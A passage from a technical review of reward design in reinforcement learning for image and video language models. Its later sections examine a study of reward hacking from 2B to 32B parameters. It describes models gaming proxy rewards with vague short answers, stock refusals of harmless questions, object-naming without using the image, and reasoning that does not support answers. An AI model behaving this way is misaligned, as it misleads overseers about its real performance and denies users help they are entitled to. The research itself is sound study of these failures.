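| Gao and colleagues, after GRPO | 62.0 | 59.8 | −2.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, untrained | 50.9 | 29.2 | −21.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, after GRPO | 53.5 | 30.7 | −22.8 |

When Zhang and colleagues removed the images from their tests, the trained model lost slightly more accuracy in absolute terms than the untrained one, but each kept 57 per cent of the accuracy it had with images. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that reinforcement learning makes models rely more heavily on text.

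The choice of benchmarks also can't explain the gap between the two groups' results. Even on the same benchmark, MathVista, blank images lowered the score of Gao and colleagues' GRPO model by 0.7 points and that of Zhang and colleagues' by 36.6. The training data, prompts and sampling differed, but one of Gao and colleagues' examples suggests another cause. The question is how many items sold fewer than five units in at least one shop. With a blank image, the model names the four items on the missing chart and gives the same eight sales figures as it does when the chart is present.

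Nobody could infer those figures from the question. The model may have memorised the chart or received the image by mistake. The researchers also used Gemini-3-Pro to shorten the transcripts, which could have introduced the figures. The example would not demonstrate reasoning from language in any of these cases, so the very small losses in this experiment need an independent check.

The evidence that models can improve without seeing their training images is stronger. Zhang and colleagues repeated GRPO training with every image replaced by a blank one or by an unrelated one from the dataset, then tested all the models with real images:

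| Training | 3B average (%) | 7B average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| GRPO with the right images | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| GRPO with blank images | 42.3 | 53.2 |
| GRPO with unrelated images | 42.5 | 54.2 |

Training on blank images gained the smaller model 2.5 points and the larger one 2.3, which were 50 and 86 per cent of their gains from ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues take the larger model's higher percentage to mean that larger models learn more from blank-image training, but it is higher mainly because ordinary training helped the larger model less.

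In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found similar proportions after training on grey images, with about half of the normal gain at 3 billion parameters and nearly four fifths at 7 billion. Better formatting does not explain this, because the proportion at 3 billion was much the same on questions where the untrained model already gave a readable answer. Yet the gains almost vanished when they removed the images from the test. The models had become better at solving problems with images, even though the images used in training carried no information. A small loss from training without images therefore does not show that a model ignores the images it is given. Showing that would require a small loss when testing without them.

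Longer training can damage visual skills while benchmark accuracy remains high. Ye and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models with real images for 400 steps, updating the vision encoder as well. The models' accuracy on geometry problems rose from 17.5 per cent to 43.6 and 45.3 per cent. On a separate test of locating named points in a plot and reading their coordinates, accuracy rose slightly from 45.5 per cent, then fell to 40.7 and 41.3 per cent. This skill therefore shows inverse scaling with optimisation steps. The case is clearer than Xu's because the second test has correct answers that depend on the image.

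The same kind of reward can also improve visual skills. *BabyVision* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 1,400 visual puzzles, with a reward for correct answers, raised its accuracy on a demanding visual test by 4.8 points, from 13.1 per cent. Ye and colleagues found that this can happen when guessing without the image earns almost no reward. They generated plots of labelled points and asked questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Each plot has a twin with the same question but one relevant difference, such as the position of the lowest point. Without the image, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model was right only 0.3 per cent of the time.

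After 100 steps of ordinary GRPO on these questions, accuracy on new and more crowded plots rose from 42.5 to 87.5 per cent. It fell to zero when Ye and colleagues replaced the test images with grey ones. In a matched comparison at 30 steps, training with grey images produced almost none of the improvement that training with the original images did. When they added a caption containing the answer to each training image, the gain shrank by nearly two thirds, although the images and the reward stayed the same.

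## Reward designs that test whether the video was used

Ye and colleagues' paired plots made guessing almost useless, but most developers of video models train on existing questions, many of which a model can answer from a single frame. Some developers have changed the reward instead. They compare the model's answers when the frames are in order and when they are shuffled, build questions from the footage itself, or reward reasoning that supports the answer.

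### Ordered against shuffled frames

Feng, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Video-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a variant of GRPO called T-GRPO, where T stands for temporal. For each video question, the model writes eight answers with the frames in order and four with the same frames shuffled. If p is the share of right answers in the ordered group and $\tilde p$ the share in the shuffled group, the bonus is

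$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0.3 & \text{if } p \ge \tilde p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every correct answer in the ordered group receives the bonus on top of its ordinary reward. According to the paper's text, the model must do better with ordered frames to get the bonus, but under the formula a tie is also enough.

Suppose the model gets six of eight answers right with ordered frames and two of four with shuffled ones. Then p is 0.75 and $\tilde p$ is 0.5, so each right answer earns 1.3 instead of 1. But GRPO rescales the rewards, and the advantages come out as +0.58 for right answers and −1.73 for wrong ones, exactly what they would have been without the bonus. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* gives the general reason. Let $c_i$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$.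 A bonus of C for every right answer then gives

$$A_i = \frac{(1+C)(c_i-\bar c)}{(1+C)\,\sigma_c} = \frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

The cancellation is incomplete in Video-R1 because the reward has other parts, such as an extra 0.2 for right answers of 320 to 512 tokens. If three of the six right answers are in that range, the temporal bonus lowers their advantage from 0.77 to 0.73 and raises that of the other three from 0.36 to 0.41. Here the bonus only makes length matter slightly less. It can have more influence on free-text questions, where the ordinary reward is a graded score.

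Even so, the model trained with T-GRPO did better than one trained with plain GRPO on all six benchmarks, using 16 frames:

| Benchmark | Plain GRPO | T-GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial reasoning) | 32.7 | 34.6 | 1.9 |
| VideoMMMU (learning from lectures) | 48.3 | 49.8 | 1.5 |
| MMVU (expert knowledge) | 62.1 | 64.2 | 2.1 |
| MVBench | 61.1 | 62.7 | 1.6 |
| TempCompass | 71.3 | 72.6 | 1.3 |
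| Video-MME | 54.5 | 57.4 | 2.9 |

The gain is smallest on TempCompass, the benchmark of temporal perception, where a reward for using frame order should help most. Removing still images from the training data lowered scores by an average of 3.0 points, compared with 1.9 for removing the reward, although still images have no frame order. Feng and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so chance could account for part of the gain.

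They offer two further signs that the model learned to use time. First, 75.0 per cent of its responses to temporal questions contained temporal reasoning, compared with 60.2 per cent after plain GRPO. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, made this judgement from what the responses discussed, so the figures do not show whether the answers depend on frame order. Second, the temporal bonus rose steadily during training. However, a model that ignores order can also earn this bonus. If it is right 75 per cent of the time whether the frames are in order or shuffled, it gets the bonus by chance on 57 per cent of questions. At 95 per cent accuracy this rises to 72 per cent, so better recognition of single frames would be enough to make the bonus rise.

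T-GRPO is meant to discourage answers based on a single frame, but its formula still gives them a bonus whenever the ordered and shuffled groups tie. A model could also earn the bonus more often by learning to answer wrongly when the frames are shuffled. This weakness is theoretical and unlikely to arise, because the shuffled answers aren't used in the update, so training can't directly reinforce them.

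Newer contrast rewards avoid the cancellation by giving different rewards to different right answers. *Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding* (2026) shuffles only the frames around the start and end of an event, then rewards each piece of reasoning according to how much less plausible it becomes to the model. It withholds this reward when the model has located the wrong event. *EvoVid* (2026) applies the idea to training questions by rewarding a model for writing ones that are sensitive to frame order, which raised the average score on six benchmarks by 0.7 points.

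*Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* proposes also training on answers to a mirrored or reversed copy of the video. If the question is about motion or order, any answer other than the original one earns a reward. If the question is about something static, such as colour, only the original answer earns it. The model could learn to fail on purpose, as it could under Xu's penalty. The static questions are a weak safeguard, because the software that separates them from the others reads only the text, and the model could learn to do the same. The paper's benchmark, DyBench, would expose this because it requires correct answers to both videos in a pair. The method improved results on paired tests, including examples with reordered segments, which were never used in training, so the model probably learned more than to switch answers.

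### What written reasoning adds

Video-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its gains could come from the reasoning, from better use of the frames, or both. In *VideoAuto-R1*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) re-tested it with and without written reasoning, alongside Qwen2.5-VL, the model it was built on. All three rows use the same limits of 256 frames and about 16,000 video tokens. Charades-STA tests whether a model can locate an event in time.

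| Model and form of answer | Video-MME | LongVideoBench | MMVU | VideoMMMU | Charades-STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, direct | 66.0 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 52.7 | 52.9 |
| Video-R1, direct | 64.6 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 51.4 | 42.0 |
| Video-R1, with reasoning | 64.3 | 59.4 | 65.4 | 52.4 | 34.9 |

Reasoning helped only on VideoMMMU, by one point, and it lengthened the average response from 18 to 386 tokens. Video-R1 scored below the original model on all five benchmarks, with or without reasoning.

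The choice of baseline may explain much of the conflict with the original results. Feng and colleagues compared Video-R1 with a Qwen2.5-VL that they also told to reason in writing. With 16 frames, that baseline scored 53.1 on Video-MME and Video-R1 scored 57.4. If being forced to reason lowered the baseline's score, some of the reported gain would come from reversing that drop. The two groups used different numbers of frames, so this remains an inference. Liu and colleagues also didn't re-test the version trained with plain GRPO, so their figures reflect the effect of Video-R1's training as a whole, not of the temporal bonus alone.

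In the Minimal Video Pairs test, a model answers the same question about two nearly identical videos with opposite correct answers, and gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Video-R1 scored 33.0 and Qwen2.5-VL scored 36.5, but the settings may differ because Liu and colleagues mark only the Qwen2.5-VL score as their own reproduction.

Liu and colleagues' own model answers, reasons, and then answers again, with a reward for both answers. On Video-MME both answers were 67.3 per cent accurate, and on MVBench the second was 0.1 points more accurate than the first. On VideoMMMU, accuracy rose from 54.6 per cent for the first answer to 58.7 per cent for the second. Liu and colleagues also found that most of the questions existing models answered correctly only with reasoning involved mathematics or physics, with symbols in the question or options. For ordinary questions about what happens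 in a video, the written reasoning seems to have little effect on the answer, which limits how much a reward for better reasoning can achieve.

### Filling a gap in the video

In *MVP*, short for masked video prediction, Sun and colleagues remove frames from a video and ask the model to put them back. The questions come from the footage, so nobody has to write or label them:

1. Software reads the video at one frame per second from a random starting point. It skips any frame that an image encoder rates as more than 0.95 similar to the last one kept, and stops at 15 frames.
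2. It hides two, three or four of these frames.
3. It mixes the hidden frames with others from nearby in the same video, to make six candidates.
4. The model has to pick the missing frames and put them in order.

Sun and colleagues made 50,000 such questions. They dropped any on which a 72-billion-parameter model earned no points in ten attempts.

With K hidden frames, each frame in its correct place earns 3.0/K points. A hidden frame in the wrong place earns 0.9/K, and a distractor earns nothing. If two or more frames are in the correct sequence but start at the wrong position, each earns another 0.9/K. The final reward weights this score at 0.9 and the answer's format at 0.1.

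Suppose the three hidden frames from the tower clip show the finished tower (A), the dog running in (B) and the blocks falling (C):

| Model's answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3.0 |
| A, B, distractor | 2.0 |
| C, B, A | 1.6 |
| B, C, A | 1.5 |

The reversed sequence earns more than half of the full score, and slightly more than B, C, A, which keeps the dog's arrival before the fall. A model that always found the three frames that belong in the gap but arranged them at random would average 1.8, or 60 per cent of the full score. GRPO still favours the correct order if the sampled answers differ in how they order the frames.

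To measure the value of partial credit, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with three versions of the reward. These are my averages of their scores on six benchmarks with 64 frames:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6 |
| Credit only for the right frame in the right place | 52.1 |
| Plus credit for misplaced frames | 53.1 |
| Plus credit for partial sequences | 53.7 |

The strictest reward alone accounts for about 60 per cent of the gain. Credit for misplaced frames, which doesn't depend on their order, adds more than credit for partial sequences. These differences are small, and Sun and colleagues' repeated runs don't show how much the results would change with different random seeds. They fixed the seeds, so their three to five runs gave identical results, which shows only that the experiment is reproducible.

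MVP is hard to answer from the question alone because the wording gives no clue to the missing frames. But a model could still answer without understanding the event, by matching the lighting or camera angle at the edges of the gap and then ordering the candidates by how closely each resembles its neighbour. Drawing the distractors from the same video makes this low-level visual shortcut harder but doesn't prevent it. Nobody has shown that the trained models use it, and the experiments include no test that would detect it.

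Some of the improvement may also come from MVP teaching models to write out their reasoning without losing accuracy, rather than to understand time better. The evaluation prompt required written reasoning, and under it Qwen2.5-VL scored only 51.4 on LongVideoBench with 128 frames before MVP training. MVP raised this to 58.6, still below the 60.9 that Liu and colleagues measured when the original model answered directly with up to 256 frames. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which was already trained to reason, gained an average of 1.7 points from MVP at 64 frames, compared with 4.0 for Qwen2.5-VL. A control trained with GRPO on ordinary questions could separate the two effects.

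Sun and colleagues compared MVP with a model trained on twice as many examples to reorder shuffled segments. MVP scored 2.7 points higher on LongVideoBench, but the reordering model scored half a point higher on TempCompass. In a separate test, MVP's scores on three benchmarks rose with every increase in training data up to 50,000 examples, so there was no inverse scaling in that range.

### Altered videos with graded rewards

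In *VideoSSR* (CVPR 2026), He, Qu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question in two existing datasets. For most questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which gives GRPO no learning signal. They therefore built VideoSSR-30K, a set of 30,000 new questions, by altering videos in known ways, and used it to train Qwen3-VL-8B on three tasks.

In anomaly grounding, software changes one part of the video, such as by turning it upside down, and the model has to predict the start and end times of that part. The reward is the overlap between the predicted and true intervals divided by the total time they cover. If the true interval is 10 to 20 seconds and the model predicts 12 to 22, the reward is 8/12, or 0.67.

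In object counting, software pastes circles, rectangles and triangles onto a few frames. For each shape, with true count y and answer ŷ, the reward is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{|\hat y-y|}{y}\right)$$

averaged over the shapes, with a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. An answer of three when there are four circles earns 0.75 for that shape.

For the temporal jigsaw, software cuts the video into equal segments and shuffles them, and the model has to give the original order. The error is the total distance of the segments from their correct positions, divided by the largest possible total, and the reward is 1 minus this error. With six segments, an answer with two neighbours swapped still scores 0.89. A random order scores 0.35 on average, whereas if only perfect answers were rewarded, a random guess would have a 1 in 720 chance of any reward.

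He and colleagues trained separate models on each task:

| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Video-MME | Charades-STA | VCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 50.3 | 7.4 |
| Anomalies, graded reward | 64.8 | 53.8 | 4.1 |
| Counting, graded reward | 64.9 | 51.4 | 5.5 |
| Jigsaw, graded reward | 64.8 | 51.0 | 15.9 |
| All three, graded reward | 65.2 | 52.1 | 10.7 |
| All three, exact answers only | 64.8 | 51.3 | 10.7 |

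Training on each task mainly improves the skill that task requires. Anomaly grounding helps with locating events, and the jigsaw more than doubles accuracy on VCRBench, which asks models to put clips in order. The other two tasks lower VCRBench scores. Graded rewards add only 0.4 points on Video-MME when the model trains on all three tasks. Increasing the data for a single task to 30,000 examples gave diminishing returns and sometimes lowered Video-MME scores, while a mixture of tasks with the same number of examples did better. This is a mild case of inverse scaling in training data, and narrow practice seems a more likely cause than the number of examples.

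The main result is an average gain of 5.1 points over 17 benchmarks with 48 frames. One of the 17 is VIUBench, which He and colleagues built from the same three tasks, and its score rose from 19.5 to 51.9. The average gain over the other 16 is 3.4 points, and more than half of that comes from three benchmarks. Two of them, QVHighlights (another test of locating events) and VCRBench, resemble the training tasks. The third, VinoGround, is a temporal benchmark that resembles them less closely, so its gain of 10.6 points is the best evidence that the model learned something general about time.

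Software chooses the answers in these tasks at random, so guessing from the text has little value, but low-level visual cues can still help. He and colleagues tried 14 kinds of anomaly and compared the resulting scores on Video-MME. Training on the four they kept (swapped colours, rotation, zooming out and mirroring) gave scores of 64.5 to 64.8, against 64.1 for the untrained model. Training on each of the four alterations of time, which included shuffled frames and fast motion, gave a score below the untrained model's. A model can spot an upside-down frame without following any event, so the anomaly task largely rewards finding frames that look odd and reading off the time. Using Video-MME both to choose the anomalies and to report results also makes the gain on that benchmark less convincing.

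The useful anomalies were mostly visual, but it is unknown whether the trained model relies on such cues when it answers ordinary questions. Its score for locating shuffled frames on VIUBench rose from 14.1 to 41.0, although its training anomalies did not include shuffled frames, which is some evidence that it did not learn a purely visual trick.

Training on questions that require the video can still improve a model's answers without it. Sadhu and Cooper trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with three mixtures of data, one of which contained only self-supervised tasks such as reordering clips and detecting reversed playback. All three raised the model's accuracy when it answered MVBench questions without frames, from 15.0 per cent to between 39.5 and 43.1. As with the CLEVRER results, better formatting could explain this, but a developer who measured only ordinary accuracy could mistake the gain for better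 use of the video.

### Reasoning that supports the answer

A model can also earn a reward for a right answer that contradicts its own reasoning. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a task in which the model predicts a person's next action from first-person video. The model reasons that the next step is to move a golf ball to the tee, then answers that it is to hit the ball with a club.

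GPT-4.1 judged that the model's reasoning supported its answer in 57.9 per cent of cases after standard GRPO training. Chen and colleagues don't say that this rate covers only right answers, so the other 42.1 per cent may include wrong ones. They argue that GRPO often makes reasoning less coherent, but their table of consistency rates has no figure for the untrained model, so it can't show a decline.

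Their remedy adds a bonus for consistency. A slowly updated copy of the model receives the video, the question and the reasoning, and computes the average probability p of the answer's tokens. The method considers only answers with at least average accuracy in their group. It caps p at 0.95, so that the model gains nothing from pushing it higher, and takes the group's mean minus 0.01 as the threshold. The reward is then

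$$R = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{fmt}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{acc}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{p reaches the threshold}]$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is the accuracy reward and $r_{\text{fmt}}$ the format reward. The method also drops the KL penalty.

Suppose four of eight answers are right, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40. The threshold is about 0.70, so the first two receive the bonus. Their advantage is +1.35, compared with +0.58 for the other right answers and −0.96 for the wrong ones. Unlike the temporal bonus in Video-R1, this bonus still has an effect after GRPO's rescaling because it rewards some right answers more than others.

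Chen and colleagues tested on three levels, from familiar kitchens (level 1) to new places and new kinds of task (level 3):

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.4 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| Consistency from a regenerated answer | 55.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 86.4 |
| Full GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |

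Removing the KL penalty alone produced half of the improvement in consistency and more than two thirds of the gain on level 3. The bonus still added 12.4 points of consistency and between 1.6 and 2.6 points of accuracy. In the version shown in the third row, the copy writes a new answer from the reasoning and earns the bonus if that answer is right. This version had the highest consistency but was less accurate than training with no consistency reward, so the two measures don't always improve together.

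The bonus discourages reasoning that doesn't lead to the answer, but it doesn't check whether the reasoning is true. In the tower example, "the last frame shows a dog among the blocks, so the dog knocked them down" supports the right answer but uses only one frame. Reasoning could also earn the bonus by naming the option before giving any evidence, or by inventing an event that fits it. And because the copy also receives the video, it may give an easy answer a high probability regardless of the reasoning. These weaknesses follow from the design, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether training exploits them.

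They also trained a model on Video-R1's data with the consistency bonus and no shuffled frames. With 32 frames at test time, it scored higher than Video-R1 on four of six benchmarks and tied on one. It scored 73.5 on TempCompass, against 73.2 for Video-R1. Only Video-R1 had supervised tuning first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. Still, a reward that doesn't test frame order did about as well on these benchmarks as one designed to test it.

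## Reward design against model size: a controlled test from 2B to 32B parameters

The experiments on T-GRPO, MVP, VideoSSR and GRPO-CARE used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their results can't show whether a larger model exploits a weak reward more or less than a small one. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao et al., July 2026) compares versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, trained under several rewards with most other settings kept the same. The experiment uses still images instead of video, and formulas or AI models compute every reward, so no human preferences are involved. The video literature has no test that varies both the reward and the model size, and this experiment is the closest match.

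### Safety questions and three rewards

The main task is a safety test in which each item has an image and a question, and the model should answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones. Yao and colleagues took the items from four public safety benchmarks and had a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, rate their risk. Items with no risk were labelled "benign", those with high risk "risky", and the rest "ambiguous". The large model also wrote the training references, which are normal answers to harmless questions and short refusals of risky ones.

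The "clean" version of the experiment leaves out the ambiguous items. Each model had supervised tuning on 2,439 examples, then five passes of GRPO over 649 questions, with eight sampled answers per question. The clean test set has 239 harmless questions and 81 risky ones. A second task, with questions about charts, has a smaller role.

The simplest reward, called outcome-only, uses the risk label and a list of refusal phrases such as "I cannot". An answer that contains one of the phrases counts as a refusal:

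| Answer | Harmless question | Risky question | Ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | −1.5 | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| Does not refuse | +1.5 | −3.0 | +0.5 |

Three small terms, common to all the safety rewards, adjust this score. An answer loses 0.01 for every word and 0.3 for heavy repetition, and gains 0.1 if it has more than five words.

The answer-aware reward also compares the answer with the reference. If b is the score for refusing or answering, c the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and s the sum of the small terms, then

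$$r = 0.5\,b + 3\sqrt{c} + s$$

The values of b also change slightly. Refusing an ambiguous question, for example, now costs 0.2 instead of earning 2.0.

The evidence-aware reward adds a check against the image. In the keyword version, Qwen3.5-397B lists the objects, people and actions in each training image beforehand, with 19 entries on average. Write m for the share of the list that the answer mentions, and u for the share of the answer's content words found in neither the list nor the reference. The reward becomes

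$$r = 0.5\,b + 3\sqrt{c} + 0.75\sqrt{m} - 1.6\,u + s$$

The last two main terms shrink to 30 per cent of their size when the model refuses a risky question, because a good refusal does not need to describe the image.

### What the outcome-only reward leaves out

"Outcome-only" usually describes a reward for matching the answer key, as in most of the video experiments. Here it means something weaker, because the reward never checks whether an answer is correct. Suppose an image shows a kitchen knife and a harmless question asks how to hold it to chop an onion. These are the rewards for three possible answers:

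| Answer | Words | Overlap c | Outcome-only | Answer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound instructions | 60 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| "You can do this in several different ways." | 8 | 0.04 | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| An apology and refusal | 8 | 0.04 | −1.48 | −0.13 |

The outcome-only reward is highest for the empty sentence. It has no term for content, and each extra word lowers it by 0.01, so short answers without the refusal phrases score higher. Adding the overlap term reverses the ranking of the first two answers.

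Yao and colleagues stress a different flaw, which they built in deliberately. Refusing a risky question instead of answering it is worth 6 points, whereas answering a harmless one instead of refusing is worth only 3. An unsure model should therefore refuse whenever it puts the chance of danger above one in three. This encourages too many refusals only if the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart. A larger model can probably do this more often, which would lower its hacking rate even if it were just as prone to exploit a reward.

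The answer-aware reward hardly changes this threshold. Its scores for refusing and answering alone still favour refusal when the chance of danger is above 36 per cent. In the clean runs, where the bonus for refusing ambiguous questions never applies, most of the improvement over the outcome-only reward probably comes from comparing answers with a reference. The experiment changed the scores and added the comparison at the same time, so it does not separate their effects.

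### Three ways to count failures

To measure true performance, Yao and colleagues used another AI model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as a judge. It receives the image, the question, the risk label, a reference answer and the trained model's answer. In one test it decides whether the answer is hacking. Its instructions list irrelevant or generic answers, unnecessary refusals, stock refusals, and answers that look safe but don't help. The reward hacking rate is the share of answers that it puts in this category:

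$$\text{RHR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if the judge labels answer i as hacking and 0 otherwise.

The newly rewarded failure rate keeps only the questions on which the training reward r is higher for the new answer than for the answer of the supervised model, which is the starting point for reinforcement learning (RL):

$$\text{NRFR} = \frac{\sum_i h_i\,\mathbf{1}[r_i^{\text{RL}} > r_i^{\text{SFT}}]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[r_i^{\text{RL}} > r_i^{\text{SFT}}]}$$

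The worse rate is the share of questions on which the new answer scores lower than the supervised model's answer. The judge scores both answers from 0 to 10 in a single call. Yao and colleagues also report the mean change in score.

An invented test of ten questions under the outcome-only reward shows how the three rates differ:

| Question | Before → after RL | Reward rises? | Hacking? | Judge's scores |
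|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, harmless | Full answer → vague sentence | Yes | Yes | 8 → 3 |
| 2, harmless | Full answer → vague sentence | Yes | Yes | 7 → 3 |
| 3, harmless | Long refusal → short refusal | Yes | Yes | 2 → 2 |
| 4, harmless | Full answer → shorter, less detailed answer | Yes | No | 8 → 7 |
| 5, harmless | Full answer → shorter, equally good answer | Yes | No | 8 → 8 |
| 6, harmless | Wrong answer → shorter, right answer | Yes | No | 4 → 8 |
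| 7, harmless | Full answer → refusal | No | Yes | 8 → 2 |
| 8, harmless | No change | No | No | 8 → 8 |
| 9, risky | Dangerous answer → refusal | Yes | No | 2 → 9 |
| 10, risky | Refusal → dangerous answer | No | No | 9 → 2 |

The judge labels four of the ten answers as hacking, so the reward hacking rate is 40 per cent. The reward rises on seven questions, and the judge labels three of those answers as hacking, so the newly rewarded failure rate is 43 per cent. Five of the ten scores fall, so the worse rate is 50 per cent.

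Yao and colleagues found that newly rewarded failure rates were higher than overall hacking rates, and infer that reinforcement learning creates failures instead of inheriting them. The newly rewarded failure rate is also higher in the example, but question 3 weakens the inference because the supervised model had already refused it. The reward for that question rose only because the refusal became shorter. A high rate shows that failures are concentrated where the proxy reward went up, which is useful evidence of a bad reward. To show that the failures are new, the researchers would also have to apply the hacking label to the supervised model's answers and exclude the questions it had already failed.

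Question 10 shows a gap in the hacking label. The judge's list is almost entirely about unhelpful caution, so a detailed answer to a dangerous request may not count as hacking. A model that answered every question fully could have a hacking rate close to zero. The worse rate does cover this failure, because the judge is instructed to give a low score when a model helps with a risky request.

### Hacking rates from 2B to 32B

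With all three rewards, the share of answers labelled as hacking fell as the models grew:

| Reward (safety questions) | 2B (%) | 4B (%) | 8B (%) | 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware, keywords | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| Answer-aware, with ambiguous questions | 30.6 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 15.8 |

These rates do not support inverse scaling in parameters. Under the outcome-only reward, the 32-billion-parameter model's rate is less than half that of the smallest model. But nearly all of the decline occurs by 8 billion parameters, and the fourfold increase from 8 to 32 billion lowers the rate by only 0.8 points, or two or three of the 320 answers.

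Improving the reward did as much as an eightfold increase in model size. The 4-billion-parameter model with the answer-aware reward had a rate of 16.6 per cent, against 18.3 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model with the outcome-only reward. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Switching from the outcome-only to the answer-aware reward cut the hacking rate by 17.1 points at 2 billion parameters and by 6.4 points at 32 billion. The proportional reduction was also larger for the smallest model, at 40 per cent compared with 35 per cent for the largest. These results do not support Yao and colleagues' conclusion that larger models make better use of an improved reward. Their other statement, that size and reward design each help and neither is enough alone, fits the table better.

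After outcome-only training at 32 billion parameters, the worse rate, or the share of answers that scored lower than before, was 54.9 per cent, and the mean score fell at every model size. Since the judge labelled only 18.3 per cent of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers as hacking, at least two thirds of the answers that got worse were not hacking by its definition. Some may just have been less detailed, as might be expected with a reward that subtracts points for every word and has no term for correctness. A drop from 8 to 7.5 counts the same as one from 8 to 0, so the worse rate does not measure how far scores fell.

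With the answer-aware reward, the mean score rose at every size, but the worse rates were 40.0, 35.3, 41.7 and 26.4 per cent for the models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each rate compares a model with its own supervised version, so the increase between 4 and 8 billion parameters does not by itself show inverse scaling. If the 8-billion-parameter model started with better answers, it had more room to get worse, and its final answers could still be better than the 4-billion-parameter model's.

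Yao and colleagues describe these figures as average improvement masking individual harm. Part of the harm could be noise in the sampling or the scoring. If the same model answered each question twice, the second answer would score lower than the first on many questions. Measuring how often this happens with the supervised model would give a baseline for the 26.4 per cent.

The row with ambiguous questions also needs care. Yao and colleagues found more hacking in this setting, but its test set has 182 questions with no clear risk level, which are hard for any model to judge. Testing both groups of trained models on the same clean questions would show whether training on ambiguous questions causes hacking elsewhere.

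Some training details also complicate the comparison by size. Only the 2-billion-parameter model used 4-bit quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, during supervised tuning. All sizes had the same learning rate and number of passes, but the appendices don't report how far each policy moved from its starting point. Readers therefore can't compare the sizes at equal distances, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did with text models. Larger models in the Qwen experiment might hack less because they resist the shortcut, because they recognise risky questions better, or because the same settings changed them less.

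The appendices list no random seeds or repeated runs. With a test set of 320, the large drop from 2 to 8 billion parameters is far outside sampling error, so the general direction is believable, but differences of two or three points are too small to trust.

A larger reward model is not necessarily better either. *HARVE* (2026) tests whether eight text reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, prefer a sound answer to one altered to exploit typical weaknesses. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several much smaller ones on most types of alteration.

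### One model family throughout

Every stage of the experiment depends on Qwen models. Qwen3.5-397B labelled the questions and wrote the training references, versions of Qwen3-VL were trained on them, and Qwen3-VL-235B judged the results. A judge model may give higher scores to the phrasing or level of caution typical of its own family. This bias may cancel out in some comparisons because all the trained models belong to that family, but the answer-aware reward directly favours words from a Qwen model's references. Part of its advantage could therefore come from imitating a style that this judge scores highly. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the limits of testing a single model family and of using a judge model in place of large-scale human ratings.

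The judge's prompt may also bias the worse rate. It labels one answer as the baseline and the other as the trained model's, and it always puts the baseline first, whereas Wei and colleagues shuffled the order for their video judges. The labels may bias the judge towards the trained answer by implying that it should be better, or against it by suggesting reward hacking. Hiding the labels and scoring each pair in both orders would easily remove the problem.

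### Keyword lists and model judges

Adding the keyword check to the answer-aware reward made hacking slightly more common at every size, by 2.2, 3.4, 2.7 and 2.2 points. Yao and colleagues conclude that an unreliable visual check is harmful because a model can satisfy it by naming objects without using the image to answer.

The formula does reward this. Suppose an answer has 20 content words, half of them in neither the image list nor the reference, and mentions none of the 20 listed objects. Adding the names of five listed objects raises the evidence bonus from 0 to 0.375. It also lowers the share of unlisted words from 50 to 40 per cent, which reduces the penalty by 0.16. After a deduction of 0.05 for the extra words, the reward is almost half a point higher, although the answer is no more useful. The penalty can also lower the reward for an answer that includes an accurate detail Qwen3.5-397B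 left off the list.

The measured effect is weaker than this reasoning might suggest. At each size, the increase is between 7 and 11 answers out of 320, which is not clearly distinguishable from chance. All four comparisons show an increase, which strengthens the evidence a little, but they use the same questions and so are not independent. The results do support the more modest conclusion that the keyword check brought no benefit.

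The alternative was to have Qwen3-VL-235B check each answer against the image during training. The reward changed by 1 if the model rated the answer as grounded in the image, 0.25 if partly grounded and −1 if not grounded. On chart questions, this lowered the hacking rate from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent.

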